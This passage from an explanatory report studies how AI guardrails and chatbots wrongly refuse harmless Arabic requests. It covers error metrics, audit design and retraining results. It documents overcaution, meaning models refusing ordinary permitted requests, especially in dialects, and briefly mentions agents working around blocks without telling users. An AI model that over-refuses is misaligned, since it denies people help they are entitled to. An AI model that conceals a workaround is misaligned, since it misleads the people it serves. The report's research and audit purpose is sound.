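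Amharic is the closest of the five languages to Arabic, since both are Semitic and neither uses Latin script. But far less Amharic text is available for training models, so the effect in Standard Arabic could be smaller. The aid worker's task might also be harder than the test because both her request and the families' messages would be in dialect. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) covers Arabic, with a false-positive rate of 2.0% in its most difficult condition, but it filters prompts and does not judge an agent's actions.

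None of these tests measured how often guards stop harmless agent tasks in Arabic. The claim that agents would fail Arabic speakers more often is therefore an inference from chatbot refusals, name screening and tests in other languages. I find it plausible for agents with small or medium-sized guards, and much less plausible for agents whose guard is a leading model. But an agent built on a leading model may still have a weaker guard, as Fable 5 probably did.

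## Which number shows that one language group bears more errors?

Even complete and correctly labelled records of how a platform moderated two languages might not show which language group its mistakes harmed more. The records yield at least five error figures, which could give different answers. The same is true of an AI guardrail, which blocks requests or tool calls instead of posts.

### Five measures and two imaginary languages

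For one language over a given period, let H be the number of harmless posts and U the number of users. The system removes F harmless posts and C posts that break the rules. Users win S appeals against wrongful removals, and the wrongful removals lead to D days of account restrictions in total.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | F / H | How likely is the system to remove a harmless post? |
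| False discovery rate | F / (F + C) | How likely is a removed post to be harmless? |
| Wrongful removals per user | F / U | How many mistakes does the average user suffer? |
| Successful appeals per user | S / U | How many mistakes do users get the platform to admit? |
| Penalty-weighted burden | D / U | How much do the mistakes cost the average user? |

In a hypothetical example, two languages have 100,000 posts each, and 1% of posts break the rules in Language A and 5% in Language B. In both languages, the system catches 80% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts.

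Suppose also that 10,000 people write in A and 5,000 in B. Half of the wrongful removals in A are reversed on appeal, but only a tenth are in B, where most people have stopped appealing. Each wrongful removal brings a one-day restriction in A and a three-day restriction in B, because B's removals mostly fall under a rule with heavier penalties. Successful appeals come too late to shorten a restriction.

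| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations caught | 800 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 990 | 950 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| False discovery rate | 55% | 19% |
| Wrongful removals per 1,000 users | 99 | 190 |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 users | 50 | 19 |
| Days of restriction per 1,000 users | 99 | 570 |

The two languages have the same false-positive rate. Language A looks worse off by the false discovery rate and the appeals, while language B looks worse off by the other two measures.

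The false discovery rate is lower in B only because B has more violations to catch, so its 950 wrong removals are counted alongside 4,000 correct ones. The lower rate does not reduce the harm to someone in B whose harmless post is removed. It is more useful to a platform deciding whether to trust a removal or send it to a reviewer.

Appeals are the weakest of the five measures, because they depend on who appeals and on how well the platform reviews its own decisions. Successful appeals are mistakes the platform has corrected, so counting them leaves out the errors that do lasting damage. The share of appeals that succeed has similar problems. According to the WIRED article *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, an internal document from December 2020 recorded that nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been shut by mistake. Advertisers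 have money at stake and may appeal more readily than other people, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users.

The penalty-weighted burden comes closest to what people mean when they say a group "bears" more errors. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a simple version for scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. If everyone rated high-risk receives the same extra penalty, the average extra penalty for people who would not have reoffended is that penalty multiplied by their group's false-positive rate. On platforms, the penalty depends on the rule and on earlier strikes, so an auditor would have to add up the actual restrictions.

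### What the 77% figure could mean

The same WIRED article says that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic "wrongly flag posts 77 percent of the time", which it calls "worse than a coin flip". Facebook replied that the figure was wrong and it had seen no evidence of such poor performance. If the figure is a false discovery rate, as seems more likely, the coin comparison is badly misleading.

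Suppose one Arabic post in 1,000 breaks the rule on terrorism and the system catches 80% of these. Among 100,000 posts, it catches 80 of the 100 violations. For 77% of its removals to be wrong, it must also remove 268 harmless posts, since 268 is 77% of 348. That is 268 of 99,900 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of only 0.27%. Removing posts by coin flip would take down about 50,000 harmless posts, and 99.9% of the removals would be wrong.

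The 77% figure therefore does not mean that 77% of harmless Arabic posts are removed. The exact false-positive rate depends on assumptions such as the share of posts that break the rule. If that share were one in 100, the same 77% would imply a rate of 2.7%.

A high false discovery rate is hard to avoid when violations are rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label random samples of tweets from one day in September 2022. Hate speech made up 0.25% of the Arabic tweets. A system that caught 80% of it and wrongly removed 1% of everything else would have a false discovery rate of 83%. When the researchers tested real classifiers on the tweets, they found that in every language, any threshold that caught most of the hate speech flagged mostly posts that were harmless or merely offensive.

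A system with an overall false-positive rate of 0.27% could still seriously harm some users. If all 268 wrongful removals fell on 1,000 harmless posts that mentioned armed groups, the system would be removing more than a quarter of those posts. A journalist in Gaza would then be far more likely to have a post wrongly removed than someone posting recipes.

The University of Edinburgh announced that more than half of the deleted posts studied by Magdy and colleagues should have stayed up. This figure is also a false discovery rate, and it applies only to that sample.

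### Why the rates cannot all be equal

When the base rates differ between the two languages, simple algebra shows that almost no real system can treat them equally on every measure, so it is still necessary to choose one.

Let p be the base rate, c the share of violations caught, d the false discovery rate and f the false-positive rate. Among N posts, the system correctly removes c × p × N. For each correct removal it makes d / (1 − d) wrong ones, so the number of wrongful removals is c × p × N × d / (1 − d). Dividing this by the number of harmless posts, (1 − p) × N, gives:

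f = c × p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d)

This is Chouldechova's equation with different letters. If two languages have the same c and the same d, their false-positive rates are proportional to p / (1 − p), which is 1/99 for Language A and 5/95 for Language B. The false-positive rate in B is therefore 5.2 times as high. The rates of two such languages will differ unless their base rates are equal or the system never removes a harmless post.

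A platform could therefore equalise any two of the three rates only by letting the remaining one differ:

| Rate that differs | False-positive rate (A / B) | Violations caught (A / B) | False discovery rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 1% / 1% | 80% / 80% | 55% / 19% |
| False-positive rate | 0.19% / 1% | 80% / 80% | 19% / 19% |
| Share caught | 1% / 1% | 80% / 15% | 55% / 55% |

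The bottom row shows that equalizing both false-positive measures can make moderation worse, because the platform would have to leave up 85% of B's violations to match A. Chouldechova suggests that unequal false discovery rates may be the best choice in some cases. In this example, that means accepting that a larger share of removals are mistakes in A than in B.

The equation helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the ratings were equally reliable and identified the same share of reoffenders in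 each group, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that output probabilities. Translated to moderation, they asked for three things:

- A score means the same in each language, so 70% of posts scoring 0.7 break the rules in both.
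- Harmless posts have the same average score in both languages.
- Violating posts have the same average score in both languages.

If the scores are accurate in this sense, they must add up to the number of violations. Let x be the average score of harmless posts and y that of violating posts. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, so x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p). For example, if violating posts average 0.6 in both languages, harmless posts must average 0.004 in A and 0.021 in B. When p differs between the languages, x and y can both match only if the system predicts perfectly, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1.

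Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the classifier with human moderators would not remove this requirement. They did not recommend one condition over the others.

How much this matters depends on the gap between the base rates. Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech in 0.25% of Arabic tweets and 0.19% of English ones. At those rates, a system that caught the same share of hate speech in both languages, with the same false discovery rate, would have a false-positive rate about 1.3 times as high in Arabic. For French (0.60%) and Portuguese (0.11%), the ratio would be 5.5. But the Arabic and English figures rest on only 76 and 58 hateful tweets, so the difference between them could be due to chance. They also come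 from an ordinary day on one platform. The sample did not include Hebrew, and base rates during a war could be very different.

### What BSR's per-user comparison establishes

BSR found more wrongful removals per user (F / U) in Arabic than in Hebrew. This comparison needs no base rates. If BSR counted mistakes equally well in both languages, Arabic speakers bore more of them on average, whatever the cause. The gap was probably wider if mistakes are weighted by their penalties, because the dangerous organisations policy carried steep ones.

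The finding leaves the false-positive rates open, because the per-user figure also depends on how much people post:

wrongful removals per user = harmless posts per user × false-positive rate

The rate of wrongful removals per harmless post could even have been lower in Arabic than in Hebrew. If the average Arabic speaker had twice as many posts wrongly removed as the average Hebrew speaker but wrote four times as many harmless posts, the Arabic rate would have been half the Hebrew rate.

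The missing posting volumes matter more to this calculation than the missing base rates. Even if 10% of Arabic posts and no Hebrew posts broke the rules, accounting for that would reduce the number of harmless Arabic posts by only a tenth. Differences in posting volume during the crisis could easily be larger.

Without a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier, the false-positive rate for hostile speech in Hebrew depends on what H includes. If H includes every harmless post, the rate is zero because no Hebrew posts are scanned. If H includes only the harmless posts that a classifier checked, there is no Hebrew rate to compare. Counting every harmless post better measures what users experience, which includes the effects of a company's decision to scan only one language.

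### Should the false-positive rate be the main measure?

The case for the false-positive rate is that it measures how likely a harmless post is to be removed, which is what an innocent user would want to know. Correct removals of other people's posts do not lower it, as they do the false discovery rate. It also doesn't rise just because a group posts more. Researchers can measure it for a guardrail by sending harmless prompts, without knowing how many people use the guardrail.

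One objection is that a gap in false-positive rates need not mean that the system applies different standards. Suppose languages A and B each have 100,000 posts. A has 1,000 borderline posts and 500 clear violations, while B has 5,000 and 2,500. In both languages, half of the borderline posts break the rules, and the system removes every borderline post and every clear violation. It therefore catches every violation in both languages, and a third of its removals in each are wrongful. Yet the false-positive rate is 0.5% in A and 2.6% in B, because B has more borderline posts.

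At a fixed threshold, a group with a higher base rate usually has a higher false-positive rate, so a gap between groups may reflect either a stricter threshold for one group or a different mix of cases. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. If that is right, the impossibility results are less troubling, because a system could have unequal rates without being unfair.

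The infra-marginality objection is a strong argument against treating a gap as proof of discrimination, but a weaker one against using the rate to measure burden. Someone in B who quotes an armed group in a news report has done nothing wrong, yet faces a higher risk of wrongful removal because other people in B write posts that look similar.

Comparing matched posts can help separate the two questions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate speech classifiers. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the study held the wording constant and changed only the group, the false-positive gaps shrank towards zero.

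In the COMPAS data, by contrast, much of the gap remained after a similar adjustment. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk rating that white defendants had. This fell to 1.7 times after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. For Arabic, the unadjusted rate would measure the errors users experience, and the matched rate would show how much of the gap between language groups comes from the way the system handles the language.

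The more serious danger is that a low false-positive rate can reflect ignorance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems in eleven languages. The harmless test sentences deliberately resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting it in order to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, profanity or open insults. Three of the systems gave these results:

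| System | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Harmless flagged, English | Hateful missed, Arabic | Hateful missed, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 4.3% | 52.7% | 100% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 28.7% | 26.2% | 63.4% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 69.0% | 60.7% | 15.9% | 0.7% |

Comparing errors between the two languages requires both the false positive rate and the share of hate missed. The keyword list produced few false positives in Arabic, but it recognised so few Arabic words that it missed every hateful sentence. Qwen3Guard had almost the same false positive rate in both languages, but it missed about seven times as much hate in Arabic as in English. PolyGuard did worse in Arabic on both measures. It was more sensitive to Arabic here than in the study by Abdelnasser and colleagues, where it caught almost no unsafe Arabic, but they used it to check models' answers, and this test used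 it to check users' messages.

The Arabic and English sentences covered the same categories but were not translations of each other, so part of each gap may come from differences in wording. The three researchers are connected to a company that develops detection systems, so they have an interest in showing that current methods fail. However, they tested only public models and released the outputs.

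The best headline figure for how a system treats a language is the false-positive rate, reported with the share of violations missed. Penalties per user better measure the burden on people, since two groups with the same false-positive rate can still be locked out of their accounts for very different lengths of time.

### Ratio or difference

If a platform wrongly removes 0.1% of harmless posts in one language and 0.4% in another, a report could describe the second rate as four times as high or as 0.3 percentage points higher.

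*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for the ratio because a difference understates inequality when events are rare. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a common research convention under which it is broadly acceptable for the shares of each group flagged to differ by less than ten percentage points. If auditors applied that limit to false-positive rates, any platform that wrongly removed fewer than 10% of harmless posts in every language would pass.

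A ratio can also hide inequality if it compares the wrong outcome. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) cites the 80% rule, an American standard under which there is evidence of discrimination if a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable outcome is less than 80% of the other group's. In the example, 99.6% of harmless posts stay up in one language and 99.9% in the other, which gives a ratio of 0.997 and easily passes the rule. The fourfold gap appears only if the ratio compares the rates of wrongful removal, which are 0.4% and 0.1%.

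The difference between the two error rates is better than their ratio for judging how much harm an improvement would prevent. A gap of 0.3 percentage points means 3,000 extra wrongful removals for every million harmless posts. Error rates of 0.001% and 0.004% could also give a ratio of four, but they would mean only 30 extra wrongful removals per million.

The difference and the ratio between two error rates can move in opposite directions. If a new model cuts false-positive rates from 1% and 4% to 0.1% and 0.8%, the difference falls from 3 percentage points to 0.7, but the ratio doubles from four to eight. Speakers of both languages are better off, but the relative inequality is worse. For rare errors, a report should give both measures and the two underlying rates, because either measure alone could make the change look like simply a success or a failure.

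When errors are common, the difference between two groups' error rates is usually more informative than the ratio. PolyGuard's false-positive rates are 69.0% in Arabic and 60.7% in English. The ratio is only 1.14, but Arabic speakers would lose about eight more of every hundred harmless messages than English speakers would.

Ratios are also unreliable when one of the rates is close to zero. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences partly because ratios can make discrimination look severe where there is almost none. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the keyword list flagged no harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the Arabic rate cannot be divided by the Hindi rate.

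Neither figure means much when it is based on a handful of errors. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation system, found that the system wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless posts in unidentified languages and four of 46 in English. The false-positive rate for the unidentified languages was therefore 8 percentage points higher than the English rate, or 1.9 times as high. With one fewer error among the 12 posts, English would have had the slightly higher rate.

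## How would one audit a guardrail for unequal errors?

To test whether a guardrail blocks harmless requests more often in Palestinian Arabic than in English, auditors need comparable requests in both languages, and enough of them to rule out chance. They also have to decide which requests were harmless, and this is the hardest part.

### Requests that people would actually write

Native speakers should write the test requests. A test translated into Standard Arabic would probably have missed all seven of Claude Fable 5's refusals of Iraqi questions. Translating into dialect helps, but the wording can be less authentic. Native speakers rated 120 of the Egyptian translations used by Abdelnasser and colleagues 4.99 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.59 for authentic dialect. Real users also misspell words, mix in French or English and write in Arabizi. A translation model may refuse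 to translate a sensitive prompt, and if auditors don't notice, they lose some of the harmless requests that a guardrail is most likely to block.

Translating a test set also limits the topics it covers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated safety tests cover the same kinds of harm as their English source. Translated sets of harmless requests have the same problem, since a set written by Americans is unlikely to include a complaint about a road with "Shaheed" in its name.

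To match topics without translating, auditors can give writers in both languages the same brief, such as "your uncle takes morphine and you want to know what dose is dangerous". Each writer then types the message they would really send. Arabic speakers should draft half of the briefs, so that the subjects don't all come from English speakers. The requests should include both everyday ones and sensitive but harmless questions about news, medicine, religion and law.

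For Standard Arabic, auditors could start with the 10,823 harmless prompts in AraSafe, the set that Zbib and colleagues used. Developers don't always use them. The tests of *Jais 3*, for example, used only AraSafe's harmful prompts and measured over-refusal with XSTest instead.

Native speakers should also confirm the dialect of each request. For *NADI 2024* (2024), three people from each of ten countries checked whether tweets were valid in a dialect of their own country. A sentence can be valid in several dialects, so a request that is natural in both Palestinian and Jordanian Arabic should count towards the results for both.

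### Harmful requests

A guardrail that blocks nothing has a false-positive rate of zero, so the test needs harmful requests too. Sabadin and colleagues recommend pairing each harmful item with a harmless one that shares as much of its wording as possible. For example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign when an adult stranger sends it to a child, but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise.

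Auditors should report the two kinds of error separately. *Jais 3* gives a single accuracy figure for XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. A model with 90% accuracy would make 45 mistakes. It could have refused 18% of the safe prompts or failed to refuse 22.5% of the unsafe ones.

If a guard model gives each request a score, auditors can also measure how well it separates harmful from harmless requests across all thresholds. The usual measure is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English and 0.59 in Arabic. Native speakers who judged the same Arabic sentences scored 0.86 on a comparable measure, so it was possible to judge them. Changing PolyGuard's threshold would not bring it close to that level. Using a larger model did not help much in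 Arabic either. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the score from 0.73 to 0.84 in English, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic.

When testing a chatbot, auditors should also read the answers to harmful requests. Zbib and colleagues examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Only 25 were harmful, while others were confused, refused in part, or steered the user somewhere safe.

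### Sampling real traffic

Testing a guardrail with specially written requests shows how it treats those requests, but not how often it blocks real users. Measuring that requires samples of both blocked and allowed traffic.

Suppose a guardrail receives a million Arabic requests in a month and blocks 2,000 of them. A random sample of 500 requests would contain about one blocked request, so auditors should instead draw 500 from the blocked requests and 500 from the allowed ones. If 300 of the blocked sample are harmless, the guardrail wrongly blocked about 1,200 requests. If 495 of the allowed sample are harmless, it correctly allowed about 988,000. The false-positive rate is therefore about 1,200 out of 989,000 harmless requests, or 0.12%.

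Complaints and appeals can't replace these samples, because they also depend on who chooses to complain.

### How many requests

Let p₁ and p₂ be the false-positive rates in the two languages. The number of harmless requests needed in each language is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 2% from 4%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests per language. Rarer errors need far more:

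| Rates to tell apart | Harmless requests per language |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.4% and 0.8% | 5,850 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% for its action classifier, so even a doubling of that rate in Arabic would be easy to miss. The required sample size applies to each comparison separately, so auditors who want a result for sensitive requests alone need 1,140 of them in each language.

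Translated pairs can reduce the number of requests an audit needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. The same reasoning applies when one guardrail judges two versions of each request. If the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 600 pairs would be enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one. A good compromise is to use native requests for the main result and a smaller translated set to check whether language alone changes the decision.

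Ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten independent requests. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions shared a passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. With grouping that strong, auditors would need nine times as many requests to match the precision of independent ones.

Running the same request several times doesn't add new requests to the sample, so auditors should average the results for each request. In one of Miller's examples, running each request twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, but further runs can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds. Miller also advises against turning down a model's randomness to get steadier results, partly because this changes the behaviour being tested.

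### Intervals and comparisons between dialects

If the guardrail blocks 23 of 1,140 harmless English requests and 46 of 1,140 Palestinian ones, the error rates are 2.0% and 4.0%. Wilson's method, which works well for rare events, gives 95% confidence intervals of 1.3% to 3.0% for the English rate and 3.0% to 5.3% for the Palestinian rate. The observed ratio is 2, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.3, so the audit would be good evidence that a gap exists but weak evidence of its size.

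Auditors should report each dialect separately, since an average for "Arabic" could hide a high error rate in one of them. But each extra dialect raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. If five Arabic varieties were each compared with English, the largest difference would have to be significant at the 1% level instead of the 5% level. Keeping 80% power at that level takes about 1,690 requests per group.

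A ranking of dialects is especially easy to misread because some dialect will always come last. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 items per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. To account for this, they shuffle the results between languages many times and report how much larger the real gap is than the shuffled gaps.

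### Who decides what was harmless?

A larger sample doesn't help if the labels are wrong or people reasonably disagree about them. Bazaid and Zubiaga illustrate this in a November 2026 study that kept every annotator's judgement of whether Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments were sexist.

Each dialect had three annotators who were born in its country, held citizenship and still lived there. Bazaid and Zubiaga added the birth and citizenship requirements after a first pilot that selected people by residence alone, in which some participants' answers differed markedly from the rest. The annotators received a written definition of sexism with examples in their own dialect. They correctly labelled at least 95% of the test comments with clear answers, and gave repeated comments the same label 93% of the time.

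Even so, all three annotators agreed on only 66% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator considered 33% of the comments sexist, and another 55%. The annotators were careful and consistent and worked from the same definition, so a good deal of their disagreement was probably real.

The small trained models and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30–45% of the disputed comments, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. False positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors but 42–58% of the trained models' errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both trained models got right. Thirty-five were religious or modesty advice, such as a reminder that the hijab is an obligation, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. The trained models more often missed sexism without an obvious insult, such as a generalisation about women inside a long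 story. One person sorted the errors into categories but didn't sort the correctly classified comments, so these counts don't give an error rate for each subject.

GPT-5.6 Terra's false-positive rate also depends on how an auditor treats disagreement among annotators. The model flagged 18–23% of the comments that no annotator considered sexist. If "harmless" instead means that at least two of the three annotators found no sexism, the rate calculated from the published counts is 27–30%. Both figures are valid, but comparing the first figure for one language with the second for another would show a gap even if the model performed equally well in both. The tests that Sabadin and colleagues used have a similar problem. The English set kept only sentences whose intended label most annotators agreed with, while French annotators considered 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful.

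The definition of sexism in the prompt also affected false positives. Bazaid and Zubiaga ran GPT-5.6 Terra with a gender-neutral definition and with the one the annotators had used. Switching to the annotators' definition reduced false positives by about 13% and barely changed the share of sexist comments the model caught. Much of the improvement came from comments criticising men, which the annotators' definition did not cover. False positives fell by about a quarter in Moroccan Arabic but did not fall in Saudi Arabic, so a mismatched definition can also distort a comparison between dialects.

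Labellers should therefore work from the guardrail's own published rule, including any list of banned groups. The annotators in Magdy and colleagues' study of deleted Facebook posts did not have such a list. Labellers should then say separately whether a guardrail ought to block the request, so that errors in the rule can be distinguished from errors in applying it.

Native speakers of every dialect are hard to recruit, but they don't have to label everything. Keleg and colleagues suggest giving text close to Standard Arabic to any Arabic speaker and saving strongly dialectal text for speakers of that dialect. Software is also better at identifying the dialect when text is strongly dialectal. For political requests, the labellers should also include people with different views of the conflict. None of the labellers should see what the guardrail decided.

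With only three labellers, a single vote can make a request look disputed, so five or more would be better. Auditors should publish every individual label and give the false-positive rate twice, once for requests that a majority of labellers considered harmless and once for those that all of them did.

### Checking an automated judge

Some systems return a code when they block a request, as Anthropic's did for the Iraqi questions. Otherwise researchers have to classify each answer as a refusal or not, usually with another AI model. When refusals are rare, that model's errors can outnumber the real refusals even if its error rate is low.

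Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real refusals and mistakes 5% of ordinary answers for refusals. If a chatbot refuses 2% of harmless requests in English and 4% in Palestinian Arabic, the measured rates will be 6.7% and 8.4%, so a doubling will look like an increase of about a quarter. If the judge mistakes 10% of ordinary answers in Arabizi for refusals, a true rate of 2% will be measured as 11.6%, and the chatbot will appear to refuse Arabizi requests almost twice as often as English ones even though it refuses both at the same rate.

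*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for this, using a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. In this example the correction is:

true rate = (reported rate − share of ordinary answers mistaken for refusals) / (share of refusals recognised − share of ordinary answers mistaken for refusals)

For English this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. But the correction needs a precise estimate of the judge's errors. If people checked 200 ordinary answers and the judge had labeled ten of them refusals, its true error rate on such answers could be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%, too wide a range for measuring a refusal rate of 2%. It is safer for people to read every answer that the judge labels a refusal, about 76 out of 1,140 in this example, plus a random sample of the rest. Where people and the judge disagree, the human label should count,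 as in the joint government tests described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

Auditors need to do this check in each dialect because a combined figure can hide differences. In the tests by Zbib and colleagues, two judges had similar overall accuracy, but one matched people on 87.5% of Arabizi answers and the other on only 77.5%. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people 79% of the time on a sample that was half Arabic and half English, but this figure doesn't show how well the judge did in Arabic alone.

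The check should also cover each chatbot separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model's answers. Auditors can also translate the answers into English and judge them again, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) did. If the gap between languages disappears, the judge may have caused it.

### What outsiders can test

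Outsiders can do most of this through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model directly. They can compare dialects, repeat requests and record any codes returned. Alseelawi and Aljumaily found the Iraqi refusals this way. If a guard model is free to download, outsiders can also see its scores. They should agree on the harmful part of the test with the provider beforehand, since hundreds of harmful requests could get their account suspended. They should also repeat some requests in the provider's own app, where the safeguards may work differently.

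Only the company can supply samples of real traffic, the number of people affected and the penalties on their accounts. It also has the thresholds and scores of private guards, and records of blocks that an agent worked around without telling the user. Outside auditors can therefore show that a guardrail treats comparable requests unequally, but they can't measure how many wrongful blocks the average Arabic speaker faces.

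The results could fit in one table, with a column for each dialect. The numbers here are invented, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Palestinian Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version, dates, API or app, settings, runs per request | Same |
| Requests | 1,140 harmless and 300 harmful, by native writers using shared briefs | Same |
| Labels | Five Palestinian labellers using the provider's rule; all labels published | Five native English speakers; same rule |
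| Harmless requests blocked (majority label) | 46 of 1,140: 4.0% (3.0–5.3%) | 23 of 1,140: 2.0% (1.3–3.0%) |
| Harmless requests blocked (unanimous label) | 27 of 900: 3.0% (2.1–4.3%) | 15 of 1,000: 1.5% (0.9–2.5%) |
| Harmful requests allowed | 60 of 300: 20% (16–25%) | 30 of 300: 10% (7–14%) |
| Gap in harmless requests blocked (majority label) | 2.0 points higher (0.6–3.4); 2.0 times the English rate (1.2–3.3) | Reference |
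| How refusals were identified | Block codes; people read every answer the judge called a refusal and 200 others | Same |
| Not tested | Arabizi, real traffic, account penalties | Real traffic, account penalties |

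## What reduces wrongful blocks of Arabic, and at what cost?

If an audit finds that a system wrongly blocks too much Arabic, its developer can retrain it, add a guard built for Arabic or change the threshold for blocking. The developer can also reduce the harm each mistake does, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. Researchers have measured how retraining affects the way systems treat harmless Arabic requests, but most of the other remedies are supported by reasoning and very little data.

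### Training on harmless lookalikes

Zbib and colleagues found that models soon refuse almost everything unless their safety training includes harmless requests with helpful answers. Someone has to produce those examples in Arabic, along with harmful ones for contrast. The work is hard to automate because AI models often refuse to translate harmful requests.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided this problem by using templates. An AI model took a harmful English request and replaced the words that made it harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. The template was harmless, so a model could translate it into Arabic and then fill in the blanks. Harmful words recreated the original request, sometimes with a local detail such as the name of a real extremist group, while harmless words produced a similar request that a chatbot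 should answer. For example, a question about making a drug at home might become one about making soap. Another model checked the results.

The researchers then trained four small open models in two stages, using data in 44 languages. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate refusals of the harmful requests and helpful answers to the harmless lookalikes, along with a large amount of ordinary instruction data. In the second, they learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. For Apertus, a Swiss model, 91% of these pairs were answers to harmless requests, so the second stage mostly taught it to answer them. The table shows the three models with published Arabic results from before and after this training.

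| Model | Harmless Arabic refused | Harmless English refused | Harmful Arabic answered | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 12.5% → 3.0% | 20.8% → 6.2% | 9.1% → 1.0% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% → 6.8% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 10.3% → 1.7% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.2% → 17.0% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 34.6% → 3.5% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Apertus got better at handling both harmful and harmless Arabic. Llama's improvement on harmless Arabic amounts to about six of roughly 500 prompts, which could be chance.

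Before the training, Olmo answered a third of the harmful Arabic requests. Afterwards it answered almost none, but it also began refusing one in six harmless Arabic requests. Its refusals of harmless English requests hardly changed, so a developer who measured over-refusal only in English would have missed the increase in Arabic.

Across all 60 test languages, the first stage increased refusals of harmless requests in these three models, and the second reduced them. Llama's average refusal rate went from 4.5% to 14.1% and back to 5.3%. In the fourth model, a newer version of Apertus, both stages reduced refusals, from 23.2% to 13.5% and then to 6.0%. Averages can hide a language that got much worse, as with the older Apertus, which improved overall while its refusals of harmless requests in Yoruba rose from zero to 27.3%.

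The loss of mathematical ability is a serious drawback for a general-purpose chatbot, though Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that better instruction data would reduce it. Llama's refusal rate on a separate English test of over-refusal also rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. An AI judge classified about a fifth of that test's prompts as harmful, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The same doubt applies to the lookalikes. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them. None of them checked Arabic. Some of Olmo's new refusals may therefore be reasonable, but that probably doesn't explain a rise of 15 percentage points.

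The method also treats Arabic as one language. Some of the benefit might carry over to dialects, since the models became much better at refusing harmful requests in 16 languages missing from the training data. But the training that Zbib and colleagues tried carried over poorly to Arabizi, and nobody has tested this method on Arabizi.

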